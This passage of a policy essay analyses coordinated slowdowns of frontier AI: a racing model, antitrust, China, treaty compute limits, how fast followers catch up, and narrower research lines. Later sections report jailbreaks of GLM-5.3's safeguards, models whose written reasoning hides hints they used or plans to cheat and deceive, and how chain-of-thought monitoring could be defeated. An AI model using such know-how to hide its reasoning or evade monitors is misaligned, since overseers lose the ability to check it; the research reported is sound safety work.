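Three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a constant share for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. If that capability share is 50%, the race takes 18 months.

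Call a model's capability F and the stock of safety knowledge S. The monthly risk of catastrophe is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having models that capable, and k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of moving quickly to stronger ones. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slowly means people spend more months living with dangerous models, but they know more about safety when each new model arrives. With the numbers chosen here, the added knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra months raise it.

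A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If they survive, one of them wins a prize equal to half the industry's total value, and each month's lead improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. A laboratory will accept one more month's delay only if the delay reduces the total risk by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly cost of waiting (0.25%), κ measures how much a month's lead matters (7.5%) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). The first term contains N because each laboratory counts only the harm its speed may do to itself. The second term is the value of taking the prize from a rival. For three laboratories, the sum is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three, none could get ahead, each would count the whole risk, and they would accept a delay that saved just 0.25%.

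| Case | Computing power used for research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back to the common-rule level | Rivals use 35% | – | 57% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
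| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing, 25% of computing power on safety | 75% | – | 54% |

If only one laboratory holds back, it achieves about 27% of what the common rule would. A voluntary version of the rule would also fail, because once all three laboratories had slowed down, each would gain by speeding up again.

In this model, the number of laboratories affects the risk even when there are only a few. Going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and going from three to four raises it by six. Beyond four, the risk stops rising because laboratories already spend everything they can on research. These results assume that adding laboratories divides a fixed amount of danger among more of them. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, it may race less hard, but the total risk still rises with every laboratory from one to five.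 Making the prize half as sensitive to speed lowers the risk to 49%, slightly further than removing a competitor does.

The last row of the table is relevant to the White House accord. If audits led all three laboratories to devote five times as much of their computing power to safety, the risk would fall to 54%. But the laboratories would also race faster, because better safety makes speed less dangerous. If they devoted the same amount under a common rule, the risk would fall to 4%.

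All of these percentages depend on the model's chosen assumptions, and they don't estimate the actual danger. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper assumes that racing laboratories spend 50% on research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so it cannot show that real companies race this hard. With a starting risk of 25%, a common rule still lowers the risk to 4%. But if the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes laboratories spend 50% on research.

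The 6% figure also depends on a rule far stricter than anything the companies have offered. They would have to cut research from half of their computing power to less than a thousandth for almost six years, while their total computing power kept doubling every six months and ended up nearly 3,000 times as large. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can sustain such growth beyond the next few years unless AI transforms the economy. A delay of at most a year is easier to imagine, but the risk in the model is then 47%. Binding every developer is much better than binding one, but a short joint slowdown would still leave most of the danger.

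### Antitrust law

American companies that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as agreements to fix prices or produce less, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to delay better models could look a lot like an agreement to produce less.

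Felstead considers several kinds of cooperation between companies, from testing one another's models and sharing accident reports to an agreed pause whenever a model crosses a danger threshold. He argues that the possibility of a lawsuit may discourage companies from cooperating, even if they would win. Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance in 2024. Felstead recommends clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies and new laws based on existing ones for joint research and information sharing.

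Existing law for joint research offers only partial protection. If companies notify the government of a qualifying venture, courts must use the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. This would probably help companies that want to share safety tests. It is much less certain to cover a pause, because a pause is meant to keep a product off the market.

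Most antitrust specialists seem to think a special exemption would be a mistake. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, collects specialists' answers to a question about this kind of slowdown. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. This worry is reasonable here, since a pause would protect the five largest developers from anyone trying to catch up.

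Another specialist saw a deeper problem in a 1978 decision, in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. If courts apply that decision to AI, companies would have to defend a pause by arguing that it helped competition, because showing that it made people safer would not be enough.

Other lawyers are less worried. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before acting on safety. The government also seems unlikely to challenge an agreement it helped to arrange. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, helps to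 lead the White House task force on AI. But private parties and state governments can sue too, and the next chairman may disagree.

The antitrust obstacle largely disappears if the government sets the limit, because companies that obey a federal law are not conspiring with one another. Antitrust law would have been a poor excuse for inaction in September 2026, since it does not prevent a company from slowing down alone.

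### China

The Trump administration's main objection is foreign competition. As one official put it in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In this view, an agreement among the five American companies would not be enough. If they stopped, training would continue elsewhere, and they would give up a lead that the United States considers essential to its security. In 1939, Joliot's group in Paris similarly doubted that everyone else would keep quiet.

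In reply, Amodei proposes asking China for three things of increasing difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would be an agreement to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Common testing of models before their release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be hardest. He argues that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and that both would be much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

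The comparison is partly encouraging, because those treaties joined two bitter rivals who both had a great deal to lose. But a missile cap left the balance between them roughly where it was. An AI speed limit would preserve the balance only if both sides started level, and a country that believed it was behind would probably ask to catch up first. Each side could also check compliance with a missile cap by counting the other's silos from orbit.

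Institutions are also becoming more divided. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, within weeks of Altman's proposal for a forum led by Washington. Görgen presents the organization as a platform for the countries that American plans leave out. Two rival bodies could still negotiate, but neither gives its members an obvious reason to accept the other's limits.

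The objection also assumes that American restraint would have no effect on China, and this has never been tested. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down somewhat when one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, because they are less afraid of losing. But the model covers companies in one country, and governments may care much more about who wins.

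### Checking who complies

Any limit on training needs some way to detect cheating, since a secret advance is worth most when everyone else has stopped. Large training runs are fairly hard to hide because they need huge buildings, enormous amounts of electricity and chips from a few suppliers. But an inspector who finds a data centre also has to know what its chips are being used for, which is harder because the same chips can run customer service or research.

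Outsiders currently know little about how much computing power each developer has. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Nobody could use information this vague to enforce a rule that limited research to a certain share of computing power.

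The promise to give evaluators the same access as employees could therefore matter more than the rest of the September statements. An evaluator with that access might notice a large training run that the company had agreed not to start. But the company would still decide what the evaluator could see, and could probably withdraw the access. The United States and China have no similar arrangement with each other.

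### Restraint by treaty

Some people want governments to impose the restraint that companies will not choose themselves. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign called Team Human that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a detailed draft of such an agreement in November 2025.

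The draft limits training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading system in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times that limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalent chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and governments would restrict research that made the limits easier to evade.

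Arithmetic helps explain why the figure is as low as 16. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit. OpenAI's entire stock of chips at the end of 2025, if it could work on one training run at the same efficiency, would reach it in about 25 minutes. Inspectors who visited once a month would have almost no chance of catching a run that short, which is why the draft calls for continuous monitoring.

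A treaty needs the agreement of governments rather than companies. Two governments would be enough to start one, and they could then bind their companies without asking them. But the draft loses the advantage of involving so few parties, because those two governments would need to supervise every owner of a small cluster, in every country that has them, and restrain researchers whose discoveries might make training cheaper. An agreement among five giant companies avoids most of this work, but it lasts only as long as training stays expensive, and how long that is depends on how quickly others catch up.

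Many policy writers think a treaty to stop frontier training is hopeless. In *AI*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Upadhyaya (2026) argues that the economic, military and geopolitical incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI, but that governments can steer it. She wants the United States and India to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger stricter testing, to limit the use of powerful models in sensitive areas, and to treat chips and data centres as strategic infrastructure. She wants them to act early, "while leverage still exists". Like Rees, she thinks the opportunity to act will pass, but she has the more modest aim of supervising the work rather than halting it.

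The strong incentives are good evidence that no company or country will stop alone. They are weaker evidence against a joint limit, which would remove part of the incentive by making sure nobody fell behind. The line between steering and stopping is also less clear than it sounds. If a model crossed one of Upadhyaya's thresholds and failed its safety tests, governments would have to decide whether to let the company keep training it. If they refused, they would be stopping it, using the same inspectors and control over chips that a treaty would need.

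## How soon do others catch up with the frontier?

The best models that anyone can download are roughly four to seven months behind the leading companies' best models. A pause that bound only the leaders could therefore lose much of its effect within a year. How much it lost would depend on how followers keep up, because some of their methods don't need the leaders' help and others would stop producing gains if the leaders stopped.

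### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Image recognition algorithms improved faster, with the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy halving every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Together, these rates would make training about 160 times cheaper in four years. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell slightly more than that, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

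The cost of matching earlier language models has also fallen. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that chips will give about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year, and cites estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Together, these gains would cut the cost of reaching a given ability by a factor of 2.3 to 6.9 a year. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost $10 million in 14 to 33 months.

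Followers can use a better algorithm as soon as it is published, but if a company keeps it private, they have to rediscover it themselves. Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that everyone has equal access to improvements, but they add that the largest developers employ many of the best researchers and may keep their methods private.

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling training costs. Each year, it takes less money to reach a given level of performance, so more groups can reach it. They call this the access effect. The performance effect is that the same investment yields better performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach new abilities before anyone else. The leaders are also spending more. Epoch AI estimates that investment in the largest training run grows about threefold a year.

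The leaders can therefore stay ahead indefinitely while everything they have done becomes widely available. The lead matters most to a company selling the best model, but the absolute level of capability usually matters more for restraint, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers is still dangerous after a better one appears.

The lead still has some defensive value, because the most advanced developers will probably encounter a dangerous ability first and can use the time before it spreads to prepare. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work better in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a strong model to find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones, than in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

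### Downloading and copying

Followers can also avoid most of the cost of training by using open-weight models. A developer that releases such a model cannot take it back, which Pilz and colleagues call irreversible proliferation. A single release can give thousands of groups, within hours, an ability that took a huge investment to develop.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning steps, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It needs access to the product but not to the stronger model's parameters. Imitating the solutions costs the follower much less than it cost the leader to discover how to solve the problems.

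The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes one unnamed American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

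Estimates of training compute give some indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though it labels the figure speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and GPT-5 scored 150. Even at the highest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, 5.3 times a year, the compute needed would fall by only a little more than half in that time.

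Distillation could explain much of the rest, but so could good engineering at Moonshot, wasteful training at OpenAI or an error in the estimate for GPT-5. Some developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which would raise the score without any copying. The comparison is consistent with the American accusation but is far from proving it.

A shortage of chips has not kept Chinese developers far behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China may have received more illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for 8 October, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia.

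Leading developers can make distillation harder. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* that Anthropic sealed the reasoning of its model Claude in October 2026 to prevent distillation. Hiding the reasoning removes some of the most useful training material, but any paying customer can still see the answers.

### The current lag

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

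How soon others catch up depends on the test. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

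Estimates for cybersecurity are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. On the short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On the network attacks, which require a model to carry out a long plan, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

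CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was less impressed by GLM-5.2, judging it significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. Aspen Digital reports that in July the British and American institutes jointly reached much the same conclusion about Moonshot's Kimi K3, although it did better than GLM-5.2. These findings are compatible with a lag of a few months, because the leaders had just made an unusually large advance. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that advance.

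In September, five months after Anthropic's announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other tests support their findings. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied published security fixes and built attacks on the flaws before the fixes had reached users.

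In October 2026, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October. This is slightly longer than AISI's four to seven months, but the two groups used different tests, so the difference is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

Followers' models may also be less safe. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and none of those techniques worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic used its head start to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Six months was enough to find those flaws, but everyone who uses the software still has to install the fixes.

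### Fixed and moving limits

An agreement could limit training compute to a fixed amount or to a share of the compute used in the largest run. Epoch AI's projections show that the two limits would have different effects over time.

To make its projections, Epoch AI first estimated the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum in roughly the same pattern as since 2010. In the median scenario, about 10 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The projections for 2030 range from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

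The actual number of models above 10^26 FLOP is hard to establish. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP up to about mid-2025, but only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It later gave a speculative figure of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which makes three, compared with a projection of about 10 by the end of the year. But three is a minimum, because eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, their developers having disclosed too little. The projection may also have been too high. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5, is estimated to have used about a seventh as much training compute as Grok-3, which came out six months earlier.

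An agreement needs the consent of developers, and 12 developers made the 33 models on the list, an average of 2.75 each. GPT-4 was the earliest, in March 2023, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have needed one company's consent then and 12 companies' consent a little over two years later. If the same average applies at 10^26, and each developer has the 2% chance of defecting used in earlier examples, a fixed limit quickly becomes less likely to hold.

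| Start of year | Models above 10^26 FLOP (median projection) | Implied developers | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 4 | 92% |
| 2027 | 30 | 11 | 80% |
| 2028 | 80 | 29 | 56% |
| 2030 | 235 | 85 | 18% |

The later rows probably overstate the number of developers, because companies that have already passed the limit will keep releasing models. With half as many developers in 2030, the agreement would still have less than a 50% chance of succeeding.

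The number of models near the frontier grows much more slowly. Epoch AI projects that in 2030 about 11 new models will have at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest run, with a range from 3 to 56. The yearly number has historically grown by 11% a year, so it takes more than six years to double. The contrast arises partly because the 235 models are a running total and the 11 are one year's releases. But it arises mostly because the leaders' largest runs have been growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, so a model near the frontier soon falls out of range.

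A moving limit therefore keeps the number of parties small, and the leaders could renew it every year, but it would not restrict the followers who matter most. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was trained with about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4 and less than half of what GPT-4 used in 2023, yet V4-Pro matched a five-month-old leading model on AISI's short tasks. It would have fallen below both a moving limit at a tenth of the largest run and a fixed limit at GPT-4's level.

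The leading group is small because its members keep increasing the size of their training runs, so the number of developers near the frontier would also start to rise once an agreement to pause took effect. If the leaders stopped at their present size, a developer whose largest run was a hundredth the size of theirs, and who kept growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, would come within a factor of ten of them after 18 months.

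A limit on ability, such as a ban on models that can carry out cyberattacks unaided, would avoid the weakness of counting FLOP. But it too would work only for a limited time, because the cost of reaching any fixed ability falls by a factor of at least 2.3 a year. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can deal with the most severe risks for a time, and that governments should prepare early for abilities that favour attackers.

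### How long would a pause last?

Suppose the leaders all stop when the best followers are 6.5 months behind, which is the middle of the October estimate for cyber abilities. If the followers depend on nobody else and keep up their present pace, they will catch up in 6.5 months. A six-month pause, like the one the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, would use up nearly all of the lead.

Catching up takes longer if followers depend on the leaders' outputs. Let r be the pace followers could keep up alone, as a share of the leaders' former pace, and suppose the rest of their progress comes from copying, which is faster when there is more left to copy. If the leaders stop training but leave their existing models on sale, a gap of G months shrinks each month by r + (1 − r)G/6.5, and the initial 6.5-month gap closes after 6.5 × ln(1/r)/(1 − r) months. If the leaders also block all copying,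 it closes after 6.5/r months.

| Pace followers could keep up alone (r) | Months to draw level, copying continues | Months to draw level, copying blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 13 |
| 25% | 12 | 26 |
| 10% | 17 | 65 |

If frontier models stay on sale during a pause, followers can keep learning from them, so their dependence on copying slows them less than one might expect. Followers who get three quarters of their progress from copying would still catch up in a year. Blocking the copying as well would more than double that time. A pause could therefore delay Chinese developers' catching up by one year or two, depending on whether distillation is the main cause of their progress or one factor among several.

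The example leaves out factors that could lengthen or shorten the time followers need to catch up. The leaders have stronger models than they release, so the true gap is probably longer. But a paused company might lose staff and customers to its followers, and AI systems that do AI research could raise the followers' own pace. Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. Once followers had nothing left to copy, they would advance at rate r with far fewer chips, so the world's best models might improve slowly for some time after the leaders lost their lead.

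If the leaders wanted a longer pause, they could ask the closest followers to join it. Four Chinese companies, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, made most of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026. Adding them to the five American leaders makes nine parties, and if each had a 2% risk of breaking the agreement, it would still hold 83% of the time. But the followers would have to accept a limit that kept them behind, and the access effect would bring the next group of followers to the same point soon afterwards.

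## Which newer lines of AI research are still small enough?

An agreement on frontier training has to include more developers as others catch up. Narrower lines of AI research might be easier to restrain, since a large field keeps producing new ones and they may each have an early period when restraint is possible, as each fission finding did. People have already asked for restraint in four: AI systems that carry out AI research, models that design proteins and genomes, training methods that would make a model's reasoning unreadable, and attempts to build a conscious machine. But all four draw their methods, staff and computers from machine learning as a whole, so the number of groups working on them today may be a poor guide to the number next year.

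### AI systems that do AI research

The leading developers now delegate much of their research to agents, AI programs that can work on a task for hours with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had built the automated "research intern" it had promised, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

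| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeed | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 (October) |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude leads | About 1% (early spring) | 26% (August) |

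The October figures come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. At Anthropic, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and the company measured this partly with Claude's own ratings. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

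Agents also speed up research by less than these figures might suggest, because the slowest remaining steps limit the overall speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This larger figure suggests that Claude's help with work it does not lead matters too, although test scores do not directly measure research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

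Perhaps a dozen developers can use AI agents for research on frontier models, but far more can use them on small models, because the agents are for sale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the performance gap between a weakly supervised model and one trained on correct answers. Agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Still, thousands of university laboratories could afford such an experiment.

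The argument about growing fields uses the number of researchers as a rough guide to how many groups can do something, but AI agents make that guide less reliable. Anthropic thinks a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and might one day do the work of 10,000 or more. Suppose a dangerous project needs 1,000 researchers, ten groups are that large, and a hundred groups have at least 100 researchers. If agents let each person do the work of ten, the number of capable groups rises from ten to a hundred without anyone joining the field. The number of researchers would stay the same even as the opportunity for restraint disappeared.

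The number need not rise everywhere. Anthropic expects that if AI systems eventually did all the research, computing power would determine how fast it went. A group of brilliant researchers with few chips could then contribute very little. AI-run research should therefore spread an ability quickly where the main barrier is skilled labour, and much more slowly where it is hardware.

Staffing a laboratory mainly with AI agents leaves fewer people in a position to object. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They are copies of a few closely related models, so if one will follow an instruction, nearly all will. Paul Berg put off his experiment in 1971 after a graduate student mentioned it to an outsider, and a laboratory staffed mainly by agents has fewer students to talk about their plans. Anthropic screens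 its agents' actions, but the company itself decides what to block. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

Nobody has yet agreed to limit this research. The July statement by employees of the leading developers, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was specifically about "automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for compulsory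 safety rules.

The people asking for limits are also doing the research as fast as they can. Between mid-August and October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose from just over $600 to $2,400 a day at list prices. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety. This is a serious objection to a general ban, because the same agents would do both kinds of work. Others suspect the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it published the essay. The timing proves little, but a company selling shares benefits if investors believe its product may soon design its own successor.

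### Models that design proteins and genomes

Biologists train some AI models on protein or DNA sequences instead of text. These models can propose new proteins for medicines, but the concern is that people could misuse them to design toxins or make viruses more dangerous. Training one of the largest costs a few million dollars, so dozens of groups could probably do it, including university laboratories, charities and drug companies. Hundreds more can use models that others have released.

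In March 2024, more than 90 protein designers published voluntary commitments, which more than 170 people eventually signed. Signatories included David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design that October, and Frances Arnold, already a Nobel laureate. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, assess the risks of their models, report worrying practices, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They did not promise to withhold any model. They said the benefits of the existing technology far outweighed its potential for harm.

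Nobody is known to have broken the commitments, but most signatories had to change very little to keep them. The most useful promise is probably the one about suppliers, because a designed protein or virus is only a computer file until somebody makes it. DNA suppliers are therefore a chokepoint outside AI. Baker and George Church had suggested in January 2024 that these companies should also log every sequence they make, so that investigators could trace one after an emergency. In 2025, however, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The team told suppliers before publishing so that they could improve the software, and it restricted access to the most sensitive details.

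Some developers went beyond the commitments by leaving data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data of its genome model Evo 2, which it released in February 2025 for anyone to download. The company EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and some toxins from the data for the open version of its protein model ESM3. Both decisions made the models less useful to researchers who study those viruses for good reasons.

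The developers kept to these decisions, which only partly achieved their aim. Evo 2 performed poorly on the viruses left out of its training data, but later that year researchers outside the institute found that further training could restore part of the missing ability. They measured how well the model predicted properties of known viruses, which is far easier than designing a new virus that works, so their result does not show that anybody could use the model to make a weapon. It does show that leaving data out of an open-weight model is more a delay than a barrier, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

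Most developers have made no such choice. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts published in February 2026, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Many biologists oppose tighter limits on models because open tools let others check their results and help poorer laboratories. That argument is strong for the great majority of biological data, but much weaker for the small part that concerns what makes a virus spread or kill. Excluding that part would inconvenience few people and might slow down someone trying to cause harm.

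### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, sometimes contains plans to cheat on a task or deceive the user, so developers use other models to read it and flag such plans. This monitoring depends on the reasoning being in ordinary language, which is a by-product of how developers build models now and could easily disappear.

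In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 other researchers asked developers, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, to preserve people's ability to monitor models' written reasoning. The researchers worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the British government's AI Security Institute and several universities and charities, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, endorsed their appeal. The main threats they saw were that developers might adopt designs in which a model reasons in streams of numbers instead of words, or might train a model on how its reasoning looks, which can make the text a less reliable guide to what the model does. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release, but they did not ask for a ban on either practice.

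Nobody can now control small experiments with models that reason without words. Researchers at Meta published a method in December 2024, a university-led team published another two months later, and any laboratory that can rent a few chips can build on them. But almost all the benefit of readable reasoning comes from the most capable models, and only the dozen or so developers near the frontier decide how those models reason. Only this small group would need to hold back, because experiments with small models hardly matter for this purpose.

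Hardly anyone has publicly opposed the appeal, though some researchers doubt that what it protects is worth much. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. A monitor that reads this reasoning will miss a lot, but it can still be useful, especially on hard tasks, where a model needs to write down its intermediate steps to succeed.

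Developers have mostly gone along with the appeal. In December 2025 OpenAI published tests of how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour in a range of models. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and training at the scale then in use did not seem to have made monitoring much harder. OpenAI also suggested that developers could accept a small "monitorability tax" by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, which would be about as capable as a larger one but cost more to run. Before the appeal, DeepSeek had already accepted slightly worse performance from R1 by rewarding it for keeping its reasoning in one language, though it did this more for readability than for safety. By spring 2026, no leading developer had announced a main model that reasoned mostly in a form people could not read.

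The clearest lapse from the norm so far was an accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the system that rewarded it, in about 8% of one stage of its training. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson likewise had not decided to defy anyone when they published their neptunium result in 1940. Outsiders learned of the error only because Anthropic told them. Companies now hide or seal most of their models' reasoning to stop competitors from copying it, so a developer could let that reasoning become less readable for some time before anyone else noticed.

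Developers have given up little by keeping this restraint, which is the main reason to doubt that it will last. If wordless reasoning turned out to be much faster or more capable, the first developer to adopt it would gain an advantage, and the others would have to choose between losing customers and giving up a safety measure they had publicly praised.

### Artificial consciousness

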